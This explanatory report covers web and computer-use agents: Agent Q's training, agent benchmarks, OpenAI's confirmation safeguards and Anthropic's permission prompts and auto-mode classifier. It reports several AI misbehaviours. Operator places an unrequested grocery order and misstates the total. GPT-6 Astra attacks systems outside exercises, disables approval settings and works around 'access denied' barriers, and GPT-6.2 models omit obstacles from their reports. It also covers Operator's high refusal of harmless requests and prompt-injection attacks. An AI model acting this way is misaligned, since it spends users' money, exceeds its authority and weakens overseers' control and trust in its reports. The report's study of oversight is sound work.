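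Suppose the reference model opens the date picker on the restaurant's page with probability 0.30 and clicks the 19:00 slot with probability 0.50. Before training, the model's probabilities equal the reference model's, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.7, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.656. The model is now more likely to set the date first, and it learned this partly from a failed booking, which it could not have done by only imitating successful attempts.

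Putta and colleagues also saved the reference probabilities with the attempts, so they didn't have to keep a second large model in memory during training.

### The test in an imitation shop

The first experiments used WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The shop has 1.1 million products taken from Amazon's website, but the agent can only search and choose among the options on the page (*WebShop*, 2022). Putta and colleagues trained their agent on 11,000 tasks and tested it on another 1,087.

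The starting model bought the right product in 28.6% of the test tasks. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts raised this to 31.3%. Using DPO to train it to prefer whole successful attempts to failed ones raised the rate to 40.6% according to the paper's text, or 37.5% according to its chart. Tree search helped more, raising the starting model's rate from 28.6% to 48.4% without any further training. The fully trained agent with search reached 50.5%.

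The agent tied with human shoppers, who averaged 50.0%. The paper's abstract says the agent beat that average, but with 1,087 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two. *WebShop* notes that some of the crowdworkers behind the human scores lacked the patience the task requires.

### The test on OpenTable

A booking on OpenTable took 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as a WebShop purchase. The researchers generated requests by combining restaurants, dates, times and user details. If the requested time was unavailable, the agent could take the closest one. It was supposed to ask the user about choices such as indoor or outdoor seating.

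| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, the starting model | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, without training for the task | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 after imitating 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| The same, then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| The same, then DPO on pairs from the tree, without the critic's ranking | 75.2% |
| Agent Q: DPO on pairs from the tree, with the ranking | 81.7% |
| The imitation-trained model with search during the task | 84.3% |
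| Agent Q with search during the task | 95.4% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement from 18.6% to 81.7%, adding 48.6 of the 63.1 percentage points. The pairs from the tree, together with the ranking, added the other 14.5 points. That gain is still considerable because it cut the failure rate from about 33% to 18%. DPO on whole attempts added less than a third as much.

If P is the share of tasks completed, p the reliability per step and n the number of steps, then P = pⁿ. For tasks averaging 13.9 steps, the untrained model's 18.6% completion rate corresponds to about 88.6% reliability per step, so it was already getting most steps right. Completion rates of 81.7% and 95.4% correspond to about 98.6% and 99.7% reliability per step, respectively.

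MultiOn advertised the result as a "440% Improvement" in its newsletter but as a "340% jump" in its *EOY Team and Business Updates*. The second figure is correct, because the new success rate of 81.7% is 4.39 times the old rate of 18.6%, an increase of 339%. The newsletter seems to have reported the new rate as a percentage of the old one instead of the increase. Both figures depend heavily on the low starting rate. The trained model's success rate was about 31% higher than GPT-4o's.

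Putta and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to judge whether each booking had succeeded. The criteria were the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. The restaurant was not among them, so a table at the wrong Lucia might have counted as a success. Putta and colleagues do not state how many bookings they tested. If there were 100 and 95 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

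The last two rows of the table also measure something different from the others. An agent that searches can explore several branches for one request, so its score is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a single attempt. The search also requires a way to check whether a branch has worked. A user at home would need a verifier for this, and errors in the verifier would lead to errors by the agent.

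### Exploring on a live website

A Go program can explore millions of moves because it only simulates them, but each attempt on a live website changes something outside the agent. Going back a page does not cancel a reservation, so an agent that completed five branches for one request could leave five restaurants each holding a table. Even the imitation stage would have taken about 3,200 attempts on the site, if the untrained model produced the 600 successful ones at its measured success rate.

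Garg had discussed the problem before the paper appeared, in the January 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He proposed training agents online on reversible tasks, such as research, and stopping them before a final step such as placing an order. That would work for much of a restaurant booking, where the agent can change the date or the city any number of times, but on OpenTable the agent had to make the final click to succeed.

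Putta and colleagues acknowledged that a searching agent can make many mistakes that are hard to reverse, especially with emails, payments and official filings. They concluded that this limits which websites people can safely use Agent Q on, and suggested additional safety checks and human involvement in training. One compromise is to search only as far as the summary page and then ask the user to confirm. The agent would then have to predict whether the last step would succeed, because it could no longer try it.

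An agent that explores also reads more pages, including ones written to mislead it. In Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, Garg described websites with hidden or planted instructions such as "Send money to this script or link", and said he had seen this happen at MultiOn.

MultiOn had promised to offer Agent Q to developers and consumers later in 2024. The documentation for the first version of its agent still listed Agent Q support as part of an upcoming release. By early 2025, Garg had started AGI, Inc., a research company spun out of MultiOn, with some of MultiOn's early team.

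### Copies of websites instead

AGI, Inc. turned to building copies of websites where an agent could do no damage. Researchers had already made such copies for testing. *WebArena* (2023) used standalone sites because CAPTCHAs and changing content made fair comparisons difficult on live sites. In *REAL*, a 2025 benchmark, Garg, Caples and colleagues added that testers cannot make a live site sell out or fail on demand, and that agents on live sites may spend money or change other people's data.

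REAL consists of 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known websites, including a copy of OpenTable called OpenDining. Prices, dates and availability are fixed. Each copy stores its state in the browser, so a program can compare the state before and after a task. Opening a particular address resets that state. An agent could complete a reservation on OpenDining, see the result and start again from the same page, as tree search requires.

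The best model in the paper's main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. People who had not seen the sites before completed 96.42%, with three minutes per task. In one typical failure, an agent that had to buy two items added only one to the cart, then checked out as if it had added both. Garg reports in *Introducing REAL Bench* that AGI, Inc.'s own Agent-0 reached 45%. These results are consistent with Agent Q's 95.4%, which came from an agent trained on one site for one task, but they show that its score is weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on ten other sites.

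A low score on REAL can also reflect the test set-up. OpenAI's computer-use model scored only about 7% on it, but OpenAI's Operator, which used that model, completed 61% of the tasks in a test on live websites with human judges, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAGI emerges from stealth with an AI agent*. The tasks differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how agents cope with unreliable websites, used REAL's AI judge instead of the program that compares states because the judge was more accurate.

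Later scores are much higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a collection of results on 233 items, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%. However, its four entries for agents that use Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from 34% to 72%, and not every agent attempted every item. Part of the apparent progress must therefore come from differences in the tasks and in the software around the model.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a larger benchmark from another group, has 10 simulated websites and 1,800 tasks, and tracks the site's state throughout each attempt. This tracking addresses the same problem as Agent Q's tree, because a record of where an attempt went wrong is more useful for training than a single score at the end. When the starting state is fixed, the site responds the same way to the same actions, although the agent may still choose different actions from run to run.

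Agents are now often trained on copies too, as in the Qwen team's practice environments. AGI, Inc. itself has moved on to general computer use, and *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported that its agent scored 76.26% on OSWorld, above the human figure of 72.36%. But a copy removes the danger only while the agent is learning. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* describes AGI, Inc.'s current agent as one that "makes purchases on behalf of users", and a real shop, unlike a copy, has no web address that resets everything.

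## OpenAI's agents from Operator to GPT-6.2: when the agent must ask

OpenAI trains its agents to ask the user before making a purchase, because a purchase can be hard to undo. The rule began in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and in GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rule only helps if the agent recognises when to ask and the user would notice a mistake.

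### Operator's four safeguards

According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the agent, OpenAI sorted users' tasks and the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. If a user asks for new shoes, searching for them and opening the checkout page do no harm, but the click that completes the order may buy the wrong pair, so OpenAI put the safeguard at that click.

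OpenAI described four safeguards when it launched Operator. The agent was meant to ask for confirmation before taking a step with real consequences, such as placing an order or sending an email. It was also meant to ask the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and it did not collect or screenshot what the user entered. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, a "watch mode" required the user to watch, and the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator also declined some tasks, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications.

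Refusals protect the user even when nobody is watching, but they also block legitimate work. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic test. It also refused 45% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release overcautious.

### How often Operator asked

OpenAI first tested the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious: an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two bulk removals of email labels.

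The company then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. This measure, called recall, does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

Early users noticed that Operator sometimes asked too often and sometimes failed to ask when it should have. Simon Willison, a software developer, observed that the agent in OpenAI's demonstration frequently asked for confirmation. Futurism quoted a user who found Operator "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it had not asked for help when it clearly needed it.

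OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks 92% of the time, confirmations alone could prevent at most 92% of errors, and users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they are shown (0.90 / 0.92) to prevent 90% of the total. A user who approves a medication reminder without reading the date would miss a wrong date. OpenAI did not explain its calculation, which may have given more weight to severe errors or counted the effect of other safeguards.

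### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he gave the agent his address and logged in to several grocery delivery services for it. He didn't consider then that these accounts contained his saved credit cards.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

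The eggs cost $13.19, delivery $7.99, service fees $4 and a bag 25 cents. Operator had added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, which brought the total to $31.43, but it reported the total as $19.68. All this took less than ten minutes, according to the column's opening, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Operator should have asked Fowler for confirmation before placing any order, but it did not, even though he had only requested a search. The other safeguards could not prevent the purchase. Takeover had worked when Fowler logged in, but Instacart had his card on file, so Operator never needed him to enter one. Groceries were a permitted purchase. Watch mode apparently did not cover Instacart, since the agent carried on after he had left. Measured recall for confirmations was 92%, so OpenAI could expect Operator to miss some, and on a site with a saved card one miss was enough for it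 to spend the user's money.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations. Users can protect themselves by removing saved cards from the accounts they let an agent use, so that the agent has to hand the browser back to them for payment.

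### ChatGPT agent and the most serious actions

In May 2025, OpenAI released a new version of Operator based on the o3 model, kept the same rules and repeated the confirmation test. In July, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and access to sources such as Google Drive. These additions gave the agent more ways to do damage. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's internet access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets, and switched off ChatGPT's memory.

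OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new agent's average confirmation recall, the share of required confirmations it asked for, was 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version. OpenAI warned that flaws in the test made the new agent's figure too low.

The card also reported recall separately for critical actions, which is more useful to a user. ChatGPT agent asked in 100.0% of the test cases that involved completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, and in 99.9% of those that involved high-stakes messages. If these figures hold on real websites, most of the cases where the agent fails to ask involve less serious actions, and it would now ask before placing an order like Fowler's. OpenAI did not state how many cases it tested, and real checkout pages vary more than any test set.

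The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. AARP, an American organisation for older people, told its readers that on-screen narration described what the agent was doing and that they could interrupt the agent or take control of the browser at any time.

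### GPT-6 Astra: a policy in the instructions

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a confirmation policy as part of its instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the policy lists when the agent must pause for approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain communications. OpenAI trains the model to follow the policy. Changing the policy is presumably easier than retraining the model.

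The company tested Astra with and without the policy in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe way to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
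|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the types tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's harmful outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so most of the improvement came from the model. The policy still prevented more than a third of Astra's failures in transactions. It had no measurable effect on data leaks, perhaps because an agent doesn't ask before sharing information that it fails to recognise as private.

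The 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions in 2026 can hardly be compared with ChatGPT agent's perfect recall in 2025. The 2025 test checked whether the agent asked before a transaction, while OpenAI designed the 2026 tasks to lead the agent into mistakes.

Astra also asks about unclear instructions. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can continue with work that does not depend on the reply, so its questions delay the user less. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. For the lamp delivery, such an agent could look up the free slots while the customer decides which Friday they meant, but it should not click "Confirm".

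Asking for permission works only if the agent waits for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked systems outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, the institute found that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, Astra's written reasoning identified the messages as automated. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may behave differently with real systems.

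### Who can change the rules

Codex also has a check, Auto-review, that takes none of the user's time. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. In OpenAI's benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

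A reviewer only helps if the agent accepts its decision. After Auto-review refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. Astra never did. But in a separate test with warnings such as "access denied", Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, and Sol did in 64%.

Users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, normally get both Auto-review and the confirmation policy. OpenAI left both out when it compared Astra with other companies' models through their programming interfaces. Developers who build their own agent on Astra will therefore probably need to write their own rules for when it must ask, and build a way for it to reach the user. They can make these rules stricter than OpenAI's, such as by requiring approval for every message. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions for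 unauthorised behaviour. When this monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the programming interface the task stops.

An agent with enough access can also change the approval rules itself. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when they met certain conditions. Astra allowed the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval of individual actions and scheduled the helper to run, all without asking. OpenAI found misbehaviour of this severity in only 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks. Even so, it would be safer if the agent could not change the approval setting.

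Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, partly because the model had acted without users' permission. It had also not accurately disclosed what it had done. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had missed the company's standard for scope, authorisation and reporting.

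OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the model for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol as the model for everyday work. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), relays that both models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, especially tests of agents at work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

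Google makes the request for confirmation part of the model's output. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released as a preview in October 2025, could attach a safety decision to a proposed click, marking it as requiring confirmation and explaining why. Google's documentation told developers to ask the end user in such cases, and its terms did not allow them to skip the question. Developers could also require approval for other actions. Because the request arrives as a separate field, the developer's program can hold back the click until the user answers. As with OpenAI's policy, though, the model first has to recognise that the click needs confirmation.

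### Five points at which a person can step in

Confirmation is one of five points at which people can correct an agent. They can also review its plan before it starts, interrupt it, take over the software, or ask it to explain an action. Each could have helped with Fowler's egg order.

| Point | What it could have done for the egg order | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview: the agent lists its intended steps | A plan that ended with placing an order would have exposed the misunderstanding | The agent may depart from the plan when it finds something unexpected, such as a minimum order |
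| Confirmation: the agent asks before a particular action | Fowler could have rejected the order at no cost | The agent may not ask, or may show the wrong total |
| Interruption: the user stops or redirects the agent | Fowler could have stopped it at the checkout | He had left the computer |
| Takeover: the user operates the browser | Without a saved card, Operator would have needed him to enter one | A saved card removes the need for it |
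| Explanation: the agent describes what it did or is about to do | The final report told him about the order | It came too late and gave the wrong price |

A user can interrupt an agent even if it has not noticed any risk, but only while watching it. With a plan preview or a confirmation, the agent asks the user to decide, so the user can do something else in the meantime. Correcting a misunderstanding at the plan preview wastes no work because the agent hasn't started yet. At the confirmation, the user can see more, including the actual product and price.

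Explanations are most useful before the agent acts. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. He looked at the browser and saw that the agent had missed a minus sign, and that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total. It also found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal.

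OpenAI's earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. GPT-6 Astra is better at adding the new requirement to the original request and continuing, so a customer could write "not the floor lamp" halfway through without having to start again.

### When asking pays

A question costs the user time and attention, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to save more than that. Let e be the chance that the agent is about to make an error, c the chance that the user catches the error when asked, L the loss if nobody catches it, and k the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

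e × c × L > k.

Suppose an agent is about to make a $300 purchase. It gets 2% of such purchases wrong, a wrong purchase wastes the whole $300, and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If the user catches 80% of the errors, each question saves an average of 0.02 × 0.80 × $300 = $4.80, so the agent should ask. If the user approves almost everything and catches only 5%, each question saves $0.30, which is less than the user's time is worth. Asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 8% of errors.

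The loss is often smaller than the price. If returning the product costs $10, even the careful user saves only 16 cents per question. This is why OpenAI considered both how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The loss can also fall on someone else, such as a customer whose data the agent emails to the wrong person, so an agent that counted only its user's losses would ask too rarely.

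On an order the size of Fowler's, asking the user saves almost exactly the 50 cents it costs if the agent has a 2% error rate and the user catches 80% of errors. But Operator made severe or hard-to-reverse errors on five of its 100 test tasks, and at that 5% rate asking would save about $1.26.

As agents make fewer errors, some confirmation questions stop being worth asking. If the error rate on the $300 purchase fell from 2% to 0.2%, each question would save the careful user 48 cents, slightly less than the question costs. On a $3,000 purchase, it would still save $4.80. A confirmation policy written for one model can therefore require too many questions from the next, if the lower error rate holds for the user's own tasks and not only in the company's tests.

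An agent can also ask only when its instructions are unclear. Suppose it makes 100 purchases of $300 with an average of two errors, and the user catches only 20% of errors. Asking every time would save $120 and cost $50, a net gain of $70. If ten of the purchases had unclear instructions and accounted for three quarters of the errors, asking only about those ten would save $90 and cost $5, a net gain of $85. The user would also have 90 fewer questions and might read the remaining ten more carefully. But the agent must be able to tell which instructions are unclear, and Operator bought the eggs although the request mentioned only finding them.

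## Claude's permission prompts: what users approve in practice

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. This could mean a hundred requests a day, and users approved 97% of them. Anthropic now has a second AI model check most actions instead. Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, but it has published unusually detailed data on how people used the prompts and how the second model compares.

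### What each product asks

Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024 with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, as a tool for developers, who decided whether and when their programs asked users for approval. A Chrome extension followed as a pilot in August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that, by default, its users granted access to individual websites and confirmed certain actions. Claude Code edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project, while Cowork does office work with the user's files, browser and apps. In March 2026 both became able to operate the user's desktop. According to AInauten's *Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork can control your computer*, Claude asked for permission first but could continue after the user had stepped away.

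| Product | What it asks about by default, late 2026 | What it does without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use tool for developers | Nothing, unless the developer adds a prompt | Whatever the developer's program allows |
| Claude in Chrome | Financial sites, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations | Most other actions that pass an automatic check |
| Claude Code | Some actions that fail the check | File edits inside the project, and other actions that pass the check |
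| Cowork | Permanently deleting files | Most other actions that pass the check |
| Computer use on the user's own desktop | Access to each app | Clicks and typing inside an approved app |

Anthropic calls the automatic check auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August, and most other Claude apps were to follow from late October. Users can still choose manual approval. Claude Code then asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In Chrome, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will visit. Once the user approves it, Claude works within the plan and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

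OpenAI's agents ask before making a purchase, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude may not do at all, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting emails. Yet Anthropic tells users in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that they are responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them, so it evidently doesn't expect the prohibition to hold every time.

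Claude's permission prompts are least specific on the user's own desktop, where users approve whole apps rather than individual actions. Trading and cryptocurrency apps are off limits by default, and Claude asks before it uses any other app. Once a user lets it into a mail program, however, it can click "Send" without asking again. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that nothing isolates Claude from the apps, so the user then relies mainly on Claude's training to avoid risky operations and on a scan for hostile instructions. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, but not when Claude deletes them by clicking.

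Cowork can also run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises against scheduling anything that sends messages or makes purchases. It says that even people who watch a task "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned.

### How supervision changes with experience

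Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the company's public programming interface. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link its actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, they could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them, and the researchers checked its judgements against internal data where possible.

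New users of Claude Code switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of these stops, to explain a vague request in 13%, and to approve an action in 11%. The researchers caution that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

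In the public sample, 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action must be higher. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one, but irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where programmers can undo most edits, so the share of irreversible actions could rise as agents spread to other jobs.

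A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex tasks less closely, even though the agent has more chances to go wrong in them.

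### Approval under constant prompting

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Users rejected Claude's plans much more often, 39% of the time. These figures don't show whether people read what they approve.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 9,990 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely. If users had exempted only safe commands, the remaining prompts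 would have been for riskier actions on average, and attentive users should have rejected more of them. They rejected fewer, although newer models may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

Anthropic then directly tested whether users pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

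The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers at work would probably catch more. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply to developers too, although part of it could be because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. If people checked the $300 purchase discussed earlier the way these testers checked commands, asking them would be worthwhile at the start of a session but not after the fiftieth prompt, when they would catch less than the roughly 8% of errors needed to justify asking.

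### Inattention or a better way of watching

Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. In February, though, it had interpreted experienced users' behaviour more favourably, arguing that they stop approving each step because they have learned to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It said the priority was "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and advised policymakers against requiring human approval for every action.

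The rise in interruptions supports this view, since people who interrupt are following the work. But they mostly interrupt to steer it. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Watching works well when a program gradually goes wrong as it is being written, but a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

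Switching to automatic approval would also raise interruptions without any change in attention, because users who approve each action can stop Claude by declining, while users on automatic approval have to interrupt. For this to explain the whole increase in interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones, assuming equally long sessions. That gap is so large that something else probably contributed, such as experienced users giving Claude harder tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how well people supervise.

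Separate interruption rates for manual and automatic sessions would help settle the question. So would the time people take to answer a prompt, since an attentive user should spend longer on a command that deletes files than on one that lists them. The best test would place harmless imitations of dangerous actions in users' own projects, with their consent, and follow the same people as they gain experience. If experienced users stopped more of these actions by watching than by approving each step, Anthropic's favourable interpretation would be right. If they missed most of them either way, automatic approval would only have removed a check that no longer worked.

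For now, inattention better explains why users approve routine commands. Users reject 39% of plans, so the same people do seem to pay attention when a question is rarer and concerns the direction of the work.

### A model in place of the prompt

Anthropic designed auto mode on the assumption that people will not read hundreds of prompts. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because programmers can review and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them.

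The classifier assesses what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Its default rules cover four broad groups of actions: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

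Auto mode treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, since the job could have belonged to someone else. By the same rule, an agent would have to ask which of two lamp deliveries to move instead of guessing.

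When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic reported in March that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of harmful actions, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as permission.

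Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Then

harmful actions that get through = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

harmless actions that the classifier stops = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40.

The classifier stops about 48 actions in all, and only about one in six is harmful. Most false alarms cause little disruption, because Claude tries another way. But they add up in long sessions, where 5,000 harmless actions would on average trigger enough false alarms to reach the limit of 20 blocks.

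If people refused dangerous commands as rarely as the 1,053 testers did, they would let 8.6 of the 10 harmful actions through. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to those testers, and at that rate it would let 1.1 through. However, those commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases often depended on how far the user's permission went. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

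The evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work. Anthropic also described actions that auto mode had blocked during internal use. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

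Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. He worries more about attackers who secretly feed instructions to the agent than about accidental damage.

### Hostile instructions in web pages

Web pages and emails can contain text written to make an agent act against its user, an attack known as prompt injection. User approval is a weak defence against it. The permission prompt shows what Claude proposes to do, but not necessarily the text that led it there, and a harmful step can look like an ordinary part of the task. The user may also have just approved 50 similar steps. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and succeeds if even one of their agents follows the instructions.

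Published attack success rates have fallen sharply. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them, which Willison called "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic now reports a rate below 0.08% for the extension in internal tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, without Anthropic's specific defences against prompt injection. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. When Claude worked through the screen, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The strongest competing model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts.

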